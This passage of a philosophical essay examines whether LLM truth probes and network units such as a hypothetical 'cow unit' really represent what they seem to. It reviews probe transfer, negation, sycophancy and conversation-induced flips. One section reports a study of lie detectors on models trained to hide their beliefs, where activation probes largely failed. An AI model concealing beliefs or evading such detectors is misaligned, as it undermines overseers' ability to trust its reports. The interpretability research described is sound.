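Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 40.8% for scientific facts, worse than guessing, and to 55.5% for companies. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts only to 52.6%. They concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

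Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that such a feature might be how closely words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. Close association correlates with truth in sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", but with falsehood in sentences with "not". Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, uncontroversial statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with their negations or opposites, and tested LLaMA-2 models on them.

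In the larger models, probes often transferred well. A probe trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false. Transfer seemed to depend on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

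Marks and Tegmark also showed the model a false statement about a Spanish word, shifted its activations along a truth direction, and measured how far this moved the model toward labeling the statement "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the false statement as confidently as a true one. They used three methods to find a direction from the statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.85. The direction found by a standard linear probe scored 0.33, and one from a method that needs no true or false labels scored 0.31. All three were about equally accurate as classifiers, so we can't tell from accuracy which direction the model uses.

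Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failures on negated statements by proposing that models represent truth along two directions. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction separates affirmative statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measures both directions again.

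The effect on a probe is easy to calculate. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe picks up the general direction with strength a and the polarity-dependent one with strength b, its score is:

aτ + bτp = (a + bp)τ

For affirmative statements this is (a + b)τ, so training on them alone gives no reason to prefer a to b. For negated statements it is (a − b)τ, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a. The product τp is 1 exactly when the city in the sentence is in the country named, so for these sentences the polarity-dependent direction behaves like the close association that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

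Poulis and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 1 on affirmative statements about cities and close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. The general direction dominated by the middle layers, so the pair of directions looks like a stage in the model's processing.

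Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at the last layers of their model. But they also used a different model, more varied statements and more complicated probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper's directions transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement.

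### What else could the direction be about?

A direction that handles negation might still represent something other than truth, such as what people widely believe, what someone is likely to write, or what the current speaker endorses. These properties occur together in most text, but some sentences have only some of them.

| Sentence and setting | True | Widely believed | Likely to be written | Endorsed by the speaker |
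|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France", in a geography lesson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The city of Paris is not in France", in the same lesson | No | No | More than with other countries | No |
| "Bats are blind", from someone who thinks so | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The city of Paris is in Australia", from a character whose role is to state falsehoods | No | No | Yes, for this character | Yes |

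Marks and Tegmark found that, among countries, the 70-billion-parameter model assigned the highest probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". They used this mismatch between truth and probability to test whether their truth directions merely tracked probable text. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained a probe to distinguish probable from improbable text, using passages that made no factual claims. On some datasets where the correlation was negative, this probe did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones. The model therefore represents something relevant to truth besides how probable the text is.

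Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Common misconceptions can, because they are widely believed but false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models into popular errors, and the probes scored well above chance on the original wording. This suggests that the activations encode more than what most people think. But the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question, so they could have exploited a difference in style between popular myths and careful corrections.

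There is also a theoretical reason to take "endorsed by the speaker" seriously. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict what came next. A truth direction is useful here because one falsehood makes another more likely. A representation of the writer's reliability would be useful for the same reason, so anyone who bases content on usefulness in training has two candidates for what the direction represents.

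*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far truth probes transfer, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four. The same probes failed in two other settings, with AUROC scores of about 0.55.

In one setting, which tested sycophancy, the experimenters asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the other setting, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Here the experimenters counted true statements as the lies, because the user expected false ones. With that labelling, a score near 0.55 fits neither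 a direction that meant "true", which should score close to 0, nor one that meant "what the user expects", which should score close to 1.

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their data. It did well everywhere, and they describe it as a domain-general truth direction. But to succeed with the dishonest character, the probe has to rank false statements above true ones, so its content can't simply be "true". Nor can it be "what the user expects", since sycophantic answers meet that expectation but count as lies. "Honest by the standards of this conversation" would fit all the cases, but so would a list of the separate cases joined by "or", which is the disjunction problem again.

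### New tasks, wordings and models

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes for different tasks on three models and found that most pairs of truth directions were nearly perpendicular, which it defines as having a cosine below 0.5. Probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. The paper concludes that models have no universal representation of truth, but its threshold is loose. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 would be much more closely aligned than chance.

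Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure anyway, because it gives equal weight to thousands of directions along which the activations hardly vary. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two directions can therefore look almost unrelated by cosine similarity and still classify the statements in much the same way.

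Harder tasks cause a different kind of failure. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but the direction learned from the easier task did not capture it.

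Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each change of wording. They added typing errors, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, translated statements into French and Spanish, and inserted negations. Because each probe learned from the altered statements, poor results could not be due to a probe fitted to the old wording. For most changes, the probes still did worse as the wording became less like ordinary text. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Negation was the exception, since retraining removed the problem. The earlier failures with "not" therefore seem to have come from the probes. With a badly garbled sentence, however, the model may not clearly represent whether the sentence is true.

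A direction found in one model can't simply be reused in another, because each model has its own activation space. Researchers can only train a new direction using the same procedure. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models.

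Cooney also tested detectors on 13 models that had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed, using the models' written reasoning as evidence of their hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that judged the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. The activation probes tracked something that accompanied lying on request but was a poor guide to concealment learned in training.

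### Directions that flip during a conversation

Even a short instruction can change which direction separates true from false. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and at some layers a probe trained on the plain statements did much worse when the question was added. But with the question in place, truth was still easy to detect, and a probe trained on one-step sums perfectly separated true from false statements about cities.

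Longer inputs can reorganize a model's representations more thoroughly. Park and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences generated by a random walk on a grid, so each item was a neighbour of the one before. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the models' internal representations came to reflect the structure of the grid, which the models had learned only from the prompt.

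Lampinen and colleagues looked for similar changes in ordinary conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and recorded its activations for the word "Yes" or "No". From general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they trained a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They then measured how well the probe's direction separated the two at different points in a conversation, using the margin:

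margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on a question where "No" is correct, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become 0.5 and 1.5, it subtracts 1.

In a warm-up experiment, the experimenters told the model in the prompt that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, and an "ethics" direction flipped too. The experimenters suspected that their direction tracked which answer was appropriate, so they trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. Its direction had to classify the answers correctly in both cases.

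This more robust direction also flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. After each conversation the margin was negative for questions about its topic, but it stayed positive for general questions. The model's accuracy on the questions changed in a similar way:

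| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

People disagree about some of the questions on consciousness, so the chakras are the clearer case.

For both conversations, the experimenters inserted existing text as though Gemma had produced it. A version of the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies had similar effects. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed the representations much less. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect than the largest version, and the 4-billion-parameter version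 showed little change.

The evidence from interventions is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no prior conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention pushed it towards "No" on questions about chakras, but after the conversation about consciousness, it still pushed towards "Yes". These activations came from an earlier position in the text than the ones that had flipped, so the experiment does not confirm that the flipped representations affect what the model does.

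### Telling the explanations apart

A flip can occur without any change of content. Someone who becomes convinced that chakras are real still means the same thing by "true". The direction could also have meant "true" throughout, while the model came to represent false claims about chakras as true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* adds that a system can represent a proposition without believing it, for example by supposing it for the sake of argument. During the conversation, the model might have been supposing that chakras were real. The stories are some evidence against this version, because they openly invite the reader to suppose things but had little effect.

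Another explanation is that the probe was fitted to a proxy, such as "the answer that suits the speaker's role". The developers had trained Gemma to be a factual assistant, so the suitable answer in the probe's training data was usually the factual one. This fits the two arguing copies well and also explains why general questions were unaffected, because a believer in chakras would agree that sound cannot travel through a vacuum. On this account, the direction's content never changed, and its activation for a false answer about chakras was correct.

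The proxy explanation predicts that if the model represents truth separately, a probe trained on many different roles could find a direction that keeps tracking truth in conversations outside its training data. Lampinen and colleagues added only one such role, the contrary speaker in opposite day, so their failure to find a stable direction is weak evidence that none exists. If probes with much broader training also flipped, the choice of training data would be a less plausible explanation.

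The model may also have moved the same content to a different direction. Researchers can test this by training a new probe after the conversation, but a new probe for chakra questions could succeed just by reversing the old one, since a flip leaves the true and false answers as far apart as before. A better test would train the new probe on some of the topics that the conversation affected and try it on the rest. General questions kept their old direction, so truth had not moved for every topic at once. A move is more plausible after the question "Is the following correct?", where a new direction separated true statements from false ones across several tasks. Even so, that direction could represent the answer that the model is preparing to give.

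To show that a direction's content had changed during a conversation, researchers would first need evidence that the direction was about truth beforehand, and not about something correlated with truth. They would also have to rule out a single content, such as "suits the speaker's role", that fits the direction's activity both before and after. A change of content has one point in its favour here that it lacked with the frozen image classifier, because the conversation's earlier text shapes every later activation. That text could play a role similar to the traveller's new memories, on which slow switching on Twin Earth depended.

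The reversed effect of the intervention after the chakras conversation is the best sign so far of such a change. If the direction had kept both its content and its use, pushing the activations along it should have had the same effect as before. But the representation may have stayed the same while the rest of the model began to use it differently, which only some theories would count as a change of content. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by intervening on the activations that flipped and measuring several effects besides the next answer. If the direction had come to mean "suits the speaker's role", moving a claim's activations along it should change whether the model repeats the claim in character, but not whether the model relies on the claim when the user asks it to step out of the role.

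Lampinen and colleagues took a small step in this direction by adding an exchange in which the user called the conversation an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras moved back towards the factual answers but remained negative. The margin for general questions fell, which none of these explanations predicts.

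## Where do trigger-based accounts fail for systems with rich internal structure?

One possible explanation for why Gemma's truth direction flipped during some conversations is that the direction kept its content while the rest of the model began to use it differently. We can't state that explanation if we consider only what triggers a state. Yet Dretske's early theory, the statistical theories and Fodor's theory all derive content from a state's triggers, though they differ over which triggers count. These theories are easiest to apply to a lone detector such as the cow unit, R, as long as we picture it with a photograph as its input and a label as its output. Larger networks have rich internal structure, meaning that many representations affect one another, several routes lead into each, and several processes use each. Trigger-based accounts can handle some of the resulting complications,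 but others require us to ask what a state does.

### Causes inside the network

A state usually correlates best with whatever is closest to it in the causal chain. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a group of neurons in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Suppose that, of everything outside the head, faces correlate most strongly with this group's activity. Some neurons in the thalamus, which passes on signals from the eyes, also become active when a face is in view, and the group's activity normally correlates even more strongly with theirs. A theory that selects the strongest correlation therefore implies that the group represents activity in the thalamus rather than faces.

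The problem is worse in a frozen network, where the connection between neighbouring layers can be exact. Let E be the condition that the weighted sum reaching R from the previous layer is large enough to make R active. Then P(R | E) and P(E | R) are both 1, and no feature of a photograph can have higher values. With the response rates from the statistical examples, R's average mutual information with E is 1.00 bits in training and 0.97 after the shift, far more than with cows or grass. R would therefore be about the previous layer in both settings and would never misrepresent it.

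Eliasmith proposes excluding any candidate that an internal computation connects to the state, which would rule out E. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations as operations on representations, so we would have to know which states are representations before applying the rule. This objection is weak for a network, because we can write down every weight without deciding what any unit represents. Their other objections are stronger. The rule still admits candidates outside the system that are too close to it, such as the light reaching the camera, or "cow-looking thing". It also excludes contents that some states may have. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that a unit might encode a language model's own uncertainty, and such a state would have to be about something inside the model.

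Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function instead, since a state may have the function of representing a distant thing even if it correlates better with a nearby one. Teleosemantics faces a similar difficulty, because its supporters have to say whether R's success depended on the cows or on the labels, but it offers a reason to look beyond the previous layer. Appealing to function means giving up the purely informational view that correlation selects the content. Correlation can still limit the candidates, because R could not have helped to label cows without carrying some information about them.

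### Two units with one content

Usher's state test allows only one state in a system to represent a given thing, because that state must be better evidence of the thing than every other state. Suppose the classifier has another unit, V, that depends less on grass than R does. The table shows how often each unit is active for each kind of photograph, and how likely the photograph is to show a cow when the unit is active.

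| Unit | Cow on grass | Cow without grass | Grass without a cow | Neither | P(cow given unit), training | P(cow given unit), deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 98% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 0.933 | 0.854 |
| V | 90% | 80% | 25% | 5% | 0.927 | 0.901 |

In training, R is slightly better evidence of a cow than V is, so R represents cows and V does not. After the shift, V is better evidence of a cow, so V now represents cows, while R passes both of Usher's tests for representing grass. But neither unit has changed, and it seems more natural to say that the network had two cow detectors all along and that grass more easily set off one of them by mistake.

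Artiga and Sebastián cite a hypothesis from psychology that infants follow a moving object behind a screen better when sight and hearing supply the same information about its path. The hypothesis may be false, but a theory of content should not rule out, by definition, that two states represent the same path. Language models may also have two states with the same content. Chalmers reports that a model seems to handle the words "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately when researchers edit its stored facts. If the model has a state for each word's meaning, both states are presumably about cheese.

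Rupert allows a term to refer to several kinds if their success rates are roughly equal, and we could similarly let several states share a content if they are about equally good evidence of it. Artiga and Sebastián reply that duplicate states need not be equally good evidence, and that near-ties can also result from persistent error. For example, a predator that confuses droneflies with bees has a bee state that is wrong about half the time, rather than a state with two meanings. It would be simpler to drop the state test, which Rupert's theory doesn't use, but then an "animal" unit that responded more reliably to cows than to any other animal would mean "cow".

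### One unit with several jobs

Conversely, a single unit may respond to cows, car doors and handwritten sevens, while later layers combine its output with that of other units to distinguish them. If cows trigger the unit most reliably, its content is "cow" under the object test. Every response to a car door then counts as an error, even when it helps the network recognize a car.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, measured how far a small network depends on its individual units. They trained it on people's judgements about 350 animals, with 36 tasks such as giving an animal's category, and with one layer that represents the current task. They then switched off different combinations of units in that layer. From the results they calculated p, the probability that a given unit is on when the network succeeds,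 and defined the unit's importance as:

importance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unit's importance is close to 1 if the task can't succeed without it (p close to 1) and 0 if it makes no difference (p = 0.5). Many units were highly active during a task but had low importance for it. Individual units also revealed very little about which task the network was performing. A researcher who labelled each unit with whatever made it most active would have labelled some units that contributed little to the task and missed what the units represented in combination.

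Perhaps a unit like R has no content of its own. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the available evidence does not justify a general belief that a network's units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of the world. He compares networks to a physicists' model of fluid flow in which everything happens at points on a two-dimensional grid. The model represents large-scale patterns of flow, but real fluids have no such grid. If R is like a point on the grid, the classifier as a whole could represent cows even if none of the four readings applied to R.

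The best reply is that theorists should apply their accounts to patterns of activity. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, holds that the representations that explain how a network performs its task are patterns spread over a layer, not the activity of single units. Chalmers reports that Templeton and colleagues (2024) searched for such patterns by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe activations inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder replaced a list of over 10,000 numbers with 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to pictures and written mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying the corresponding activity in Claude made it keep writing about the bridge. But other bridges could also activate that unit, and just under half of the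 units seemed to have a clear interpretation, which Claude itself supplied.

Another objection is more pressing for patterns than for units. Artiga and Sebastián point out that every state carries information about its causes, so information can't explain why only some states are representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is a serious problem, because a theory that gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean something already explains why it means anything. This is a fair answer if few states meet the conditions. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find some that correlate with almost any property, though most of these make no difference to what the network does.

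### Many routes to one concept

A network trained on farm videos with sound might activate its cow state in response to an animal's outline, a moo, the word "cow" in a caption, a milking parlour, or grass. If the other triggers still work, we can't conclude that the state is about the sound just because mooing is the most reliable trigger in thick fog, or that its content has changed just because grass no longer triggers it.

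Fodor can reply that content depends on the lawful connection between cows and the state, and that the routes only sustain this connection. The Encyclopedia notes that causal theorists typically hold that such laws depend on underlying mechanisms, such as the visual system. Losing one mechanism does not end the connection if others remain, just as someone who goes deaf can still think about cows.

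According to the Encyclopedia, Jason Bridges (2006) argued that causal theorists cannot cite a mechanism to explain why states that mean "cow" are reliably caused by cows, because on their theory meaning "cow" just is being reliably caused by cows. Similarly, no mechanism gives gold the atomic number 79, because having that number is what it is to be gold. Rupert answers that natural scientists don't appeal to such definitions of what a thing is, so a theory of content need not do so either. The wiring can also explain how cows come to trigger a particular state without conflicting with the theory, because that is a separate question from what the state's meaning "cow" consists in.

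It is harder to explain why the texture of grass should count as a route from cows to R, when grass could have its own lawful connection with R. If this were the only route, we couldn't tell which connection R has. In the video network, the other routes to R include an outline, a moo, a caption and a milking parlour, which have little in common except cows, and grass explains none of them. Rich internal structure therefore gives Fodor more evidence that R means "cow" than a single unit does, although "farm" would also explain several of the routes.

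Robert Cummins (1997) raised a different objection about routes, which the Encyclopedia also reports. He argued that to recognize dogs, a system needs a theory of dogs, for example that they have fur and tails, and representations to hold that theory. So it apparently can't acquire representations by first becoming able to detect things. This objection is less convincing for trained networks because, as Shea explains, a basic network's memory of its training is implicit in how it responds to inputs. It can therefore use fur to detect dogs without first storing a statement that dogs have fur.

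### A detector that the network overrules

A network can contain a detector that follows the proxy without being misled by it. Suppose we add to the cow classifier a unit, K, that responds to the flags and bunkers of golf courses, and that later layers calculate the score for "cow" as:

score = R × (1 − K) + 2V

On a golf course K is 1, so R adds nothing to the score. The fairway activates R but not V, and the network correctly outputs "no cow". Accuracy tests would not reveal that R had failed to follow cows. Something similar happened in the classifiers with retrained last layers, where new weights reduced the influence of the background without changing the activations that carried it.

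The formula would be the same whether R wrongly indicates a cow or correctly indicates grass, which the network has learned is poor evidence of a cow on a golf course. But the formula does show that the network's ability to tell cows from grass does not depend on R alone. If R came to follow grass more closely, the system as a whole might still represent cows as well as before.

We could assign content to R and K together, or to a later state that combines them, but a list of triggers isn't enough to justify that choice. If golf courses are common, "R active and K inactive" is better evidence of a cow than R alone. However, many other combinations of units also correlate with cows. We choose this one because later layers use R and K together, and a list of triggers doesn't include that fact.

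### Concepts without a trigger

It is hard to say what would trigger a representation of negation. A state that responds to the word "not" could just be about the word, and negation itself is an abstract operation, so it can't cause anything. The Encyclopedia reports that causal theorists typically concede such cases. They offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for content, and suppose that logical and mathematical terms get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their relations to other terms.

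Trigger-based accounts can more easily handle relations between visible things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a network that compares two pairs of items and reports whether both pairs match or both fail to match. Suppose one pair consists of faces, and part of the network represents whether they have the same expression. No particular face triggers the state that represents "same", since two smiles and two frowns both produce it. Yet when the network runs normally, that state correlates perfectly with sameness of expression. If we let relations count as triggers, the theory can handle this case.

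Trigger-based accounts need a different answer for things that don't exist. A language model trained on stories may have a state that represents unicorns, although no unicorn has ever caused anything. A causal theorist could say that unicorns would trigger the state if there were any, or that the state is built from representations of a horse and a horn. The first reply appeals to laws, and the Encyclopedia notes that this fails for Vulcan, a planet that never existed, because laws relate properties, not individuals.

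Systems also fail to observe some real things. *The Pointers Problem*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, discusses latent variables, the parts of a person's model of the world that she does not observe directly. An AI system might try to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Suppose one world contains a genocide in an obscure country that the pictures don't show. She ranks it about equal to a similar world without the genocide, although she would prefer the world without it.

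She cares about the genocide, but her rankings depend on the pictures. To act on her values, the system has to find something in its own model or in the world that corresponds to her variable. There may be no such thing, for example if someone cares about the wishes of ghosts. Even if the system's model contains a suitable variable, its designers have to identify it before they can train the system to act on it. If they looked for a variable that correlates with her rankings, they would find one that tracks what appears in the pictures.

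An informational theorist can reply that hidden things often leave evidence elsewhere. When a cow walks behind a barn, a state in the video network can stay active and correlate with the cow's presence even though no camera shows it. The woman's concept of genocide presumably correlates with real genocides in a similar way, through news reports and testimony. But it may correlate even better with the reports themselves, so we again have to choose between a near cause and a distant one. The best reason to say that her concept is about killing is that it would lead her to try to stop the killing, and she would not be satisfied if only the reports stopped.

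### Adding use to information

Chalmers finds two principles behind many theories of content. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, a state represents X roughly when it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. He notes that the information principle seems to work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for abstract concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly appeal to both.

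Methods for interpreting networks rely on the same two principles, with probes used to detect information and causal tracing to detect its use. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then restored activations at different layers to find which brought the answer back. When they edited the layer they identified so that the model produced "Rome", related outputs also changed, such as its advice on where to fly to see the tower. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The changed travel advice suggests that the edited state was about the tower's location, while the failure on the reversed prompt suggests something closer to a link between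 words.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) combined the two principles in a set of criteria for studying language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. A pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could misrepresent Z.

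The state that compares two faces meets all three conditions. It correlates with sameness of expression, the network can't answer correctly without it, and it could be active when one face smiles and the other frowns, which would help explain a wrong answer. The conditions also exclude directions that carry information but don't affect what the network does.

Harding's criteria for representation refer to a task, so a state could represent something for one task but not for another. *Representation in large language models* argues that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. It also argues that her third criterion, on misrepresentation, is unnecessary because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Chalmers likewise regards the possibility of misrepresentation as a test that a theory of content should pass,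 rather than something that determines content.

R meets Harding's criteria for representing cows: it carries information about cows, the classifier uses it to produce labels, and it could be active when no cow is present. But R also meets the first and third criteria for grass, and we can't tell which information the classifier uses by switching R off, because that removes both kinds. The criteria help to show that R is a representation, but not whether it represents cows or grass.

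Baker and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the candidate contents. We can make an assumption about the task, for example that faces matter more to an animal than things that look like faces, so that its response to a face-like rock is an error. Or we can require information to be in a usable format, such as one that a linear decoder can extract, and treat the best decoder's mistakes as misrepresentations. They add that the information must also reach other parts of the system, or it plays no role in behaviour. For R, the first approach gives "cow" if we assume that the classifier's task concerns cows, which a defender of "grass" may not grant. The second lets us build one linear decoder for cows and another for grass, each with its own mistakes.

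### When use says little

Shea's distinction between two styles of computation helps explain why R's use is such weak evidence. A computational step is content-specific if it tends to lead to correct results only because of the particular contents involved. An image classifier's step from certain patterns to the label "train" works because those patterns usually come from pictures of trains, and it gives no guidance about other patterns. A step that is not content-specific applies the same procedure to any input. An example is the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies", which would be equally valid if it were about cows and mooing.

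The step from R to the label "cow" is content-specific. If R means "cow", an accurate R always leads to the right label, whereas if R means "grass", an accurate R led to the right label in most training photographs but often leads to the wrong one after the shift. Gradient descent would have strengthened the step in either case, so we can't infer R's content from the step's existence.

We could learn more about what R means if the system used it more flexibly. Shea describes networks with an added memory that compare the current situation with every stored one by the same procedure, and he argues that human concepts take part in both this kind of computation and less flexible kinds. Suppose a system could combine R with anything else it had learned, and concluded from R's activity that the field contained something that gives milk, has four legs and might walk away. These conclusions would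 usually be true if R meant "cow" and was correct, but they would not follow if R meant "grass".

Even when a system uses a concept in many ways, its behaviour can fit more than one interpretation. Chalmers gives the classic principle that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin on the way. On this principle, they might have wanted to reach the end, or they might have wanted the coin and believed that it was always at the end. Both interpretations fit because we can attribute whichever belief suits the desire. To test the belief separately, we would need other behaviour that depends on where the agent represents the coin as being.

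The example also shows that how an agent uses a state can follow the proxy. The state's content is the end of the level if content depends on where the state leads the agent now, but the coin if it depends on what made the behaviour worth reinforcing. Considering use as well as information therefore brings back the earlier disagreement about normal conditions, this time about the state's effects.

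### Four tests for the cow unit

We can still combine the two kinds of evidence in an experiment on R. Suppose we have the current network and a copy saved before the shift, and can train more copies. Suppose also that the network both labels photographs and fills in hidden patches of them, so that R has more than one use.

| Test | Favours "cow" | Favours "grass" | Does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
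| Show cows and grass separately | R responds to cows wherever they stand | R responds to grass with or without cows | R responds to both about equally |
| Raise R's activation | The network fills hidden patches with legs and horns | The network fills hidden patches with grass | Only the label changes |
| Look for another cow state | There is none, and the network relies on R for cows | The network uses another state for cows on sand | Another state duplicates R |
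| Correct the network's mistakes | R changes until it tracks cows | R stays the same, and later layers rely on it less | Different copies change in different ways |

The photographs in the first test should include all four combinations of cow and grass equally often, with fences and other possible proxies balanced too. At the response rates in the earlier table, adding a cow raises R's rate of activity by an average of 53 percentage points and adding grass raises it by 43, so R responds to both, but slightly more to cows. For the original version of R, which was inactive for cows on sand, the test would clearly favour "grass" as the content. But a supporter of Millikan could accept this result and still hold that R was wrong about cows, because the test measures R's present responses, not its function.

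To intervene on R, we could hide part of a beach photograph and raise R to the level it usually has for a cow on grass. Raising it further might put the network into a state that no photograph produces. If the network fills the gap with legs, that is what we would expect if R detected cows, but the network might also have learned to expect legs wherever it detects grass. We should repeat the test with gaps of different sizes and in different places, because a grass detector should affect predictions about the ground even far from where an animal would stand.

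Switching R off is less informative if another unit, V, duplicates it. Suppose the network succeeds whenever R or V is on. R is then on in two of the three successful on-off combinations. If we weight those three equally, Nam and colleagues' formula gives R an importance of only 0.08, even though the network fails when both units are off. Their method can still reveal the connection between R and V, because it also compares the joint uncertainty about all the units with the sum of the uncertainties about each. Here the joint uncertainty is about 14% lower than the sum, compared with an average of 4.6% in their own network.

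We can look for another cow state by training a probe on the balanced photographs without R's activation, then changing the activations the probe relies on to check that the network uses them. If we find a state that responds to cows on sand and raises the score for "cow", the network has another way to represent cows, which makes it more plausible that R supplied evidence from the background. This is not conclusive, since a network can have two cow detectors of different quality, as V shows. If we find nothing, R is the best candidate for a cow state, but the network may not have one.

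The last test applies Buckner's idea that content depends on how a system would correct itself. We would train many copies on photographs in which cows and grass vary independently, and compare changes in the weights leading into R with changes in the weights leading out. Since someone chose the cow labels, we should also train other copies to label grass. If R becomes a good grass detector just as easily, the experiment shows that training can reshape R, but gives no reason to think R was about cows beforehand. Buckner would prefer copies that learned only from hidden patches, because his theory excludes correction by a teacher.

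These tests can show re-pointing only if the network kept learning, because a frozen network would give exactly the same results as its saved copy. Results that favoured "cow" in the saved copy and "grass" in the current one would be good evidence that R's content had changed. If both copies gave mixed results on all four tests, we would have some reason to say that R's content was never settled.

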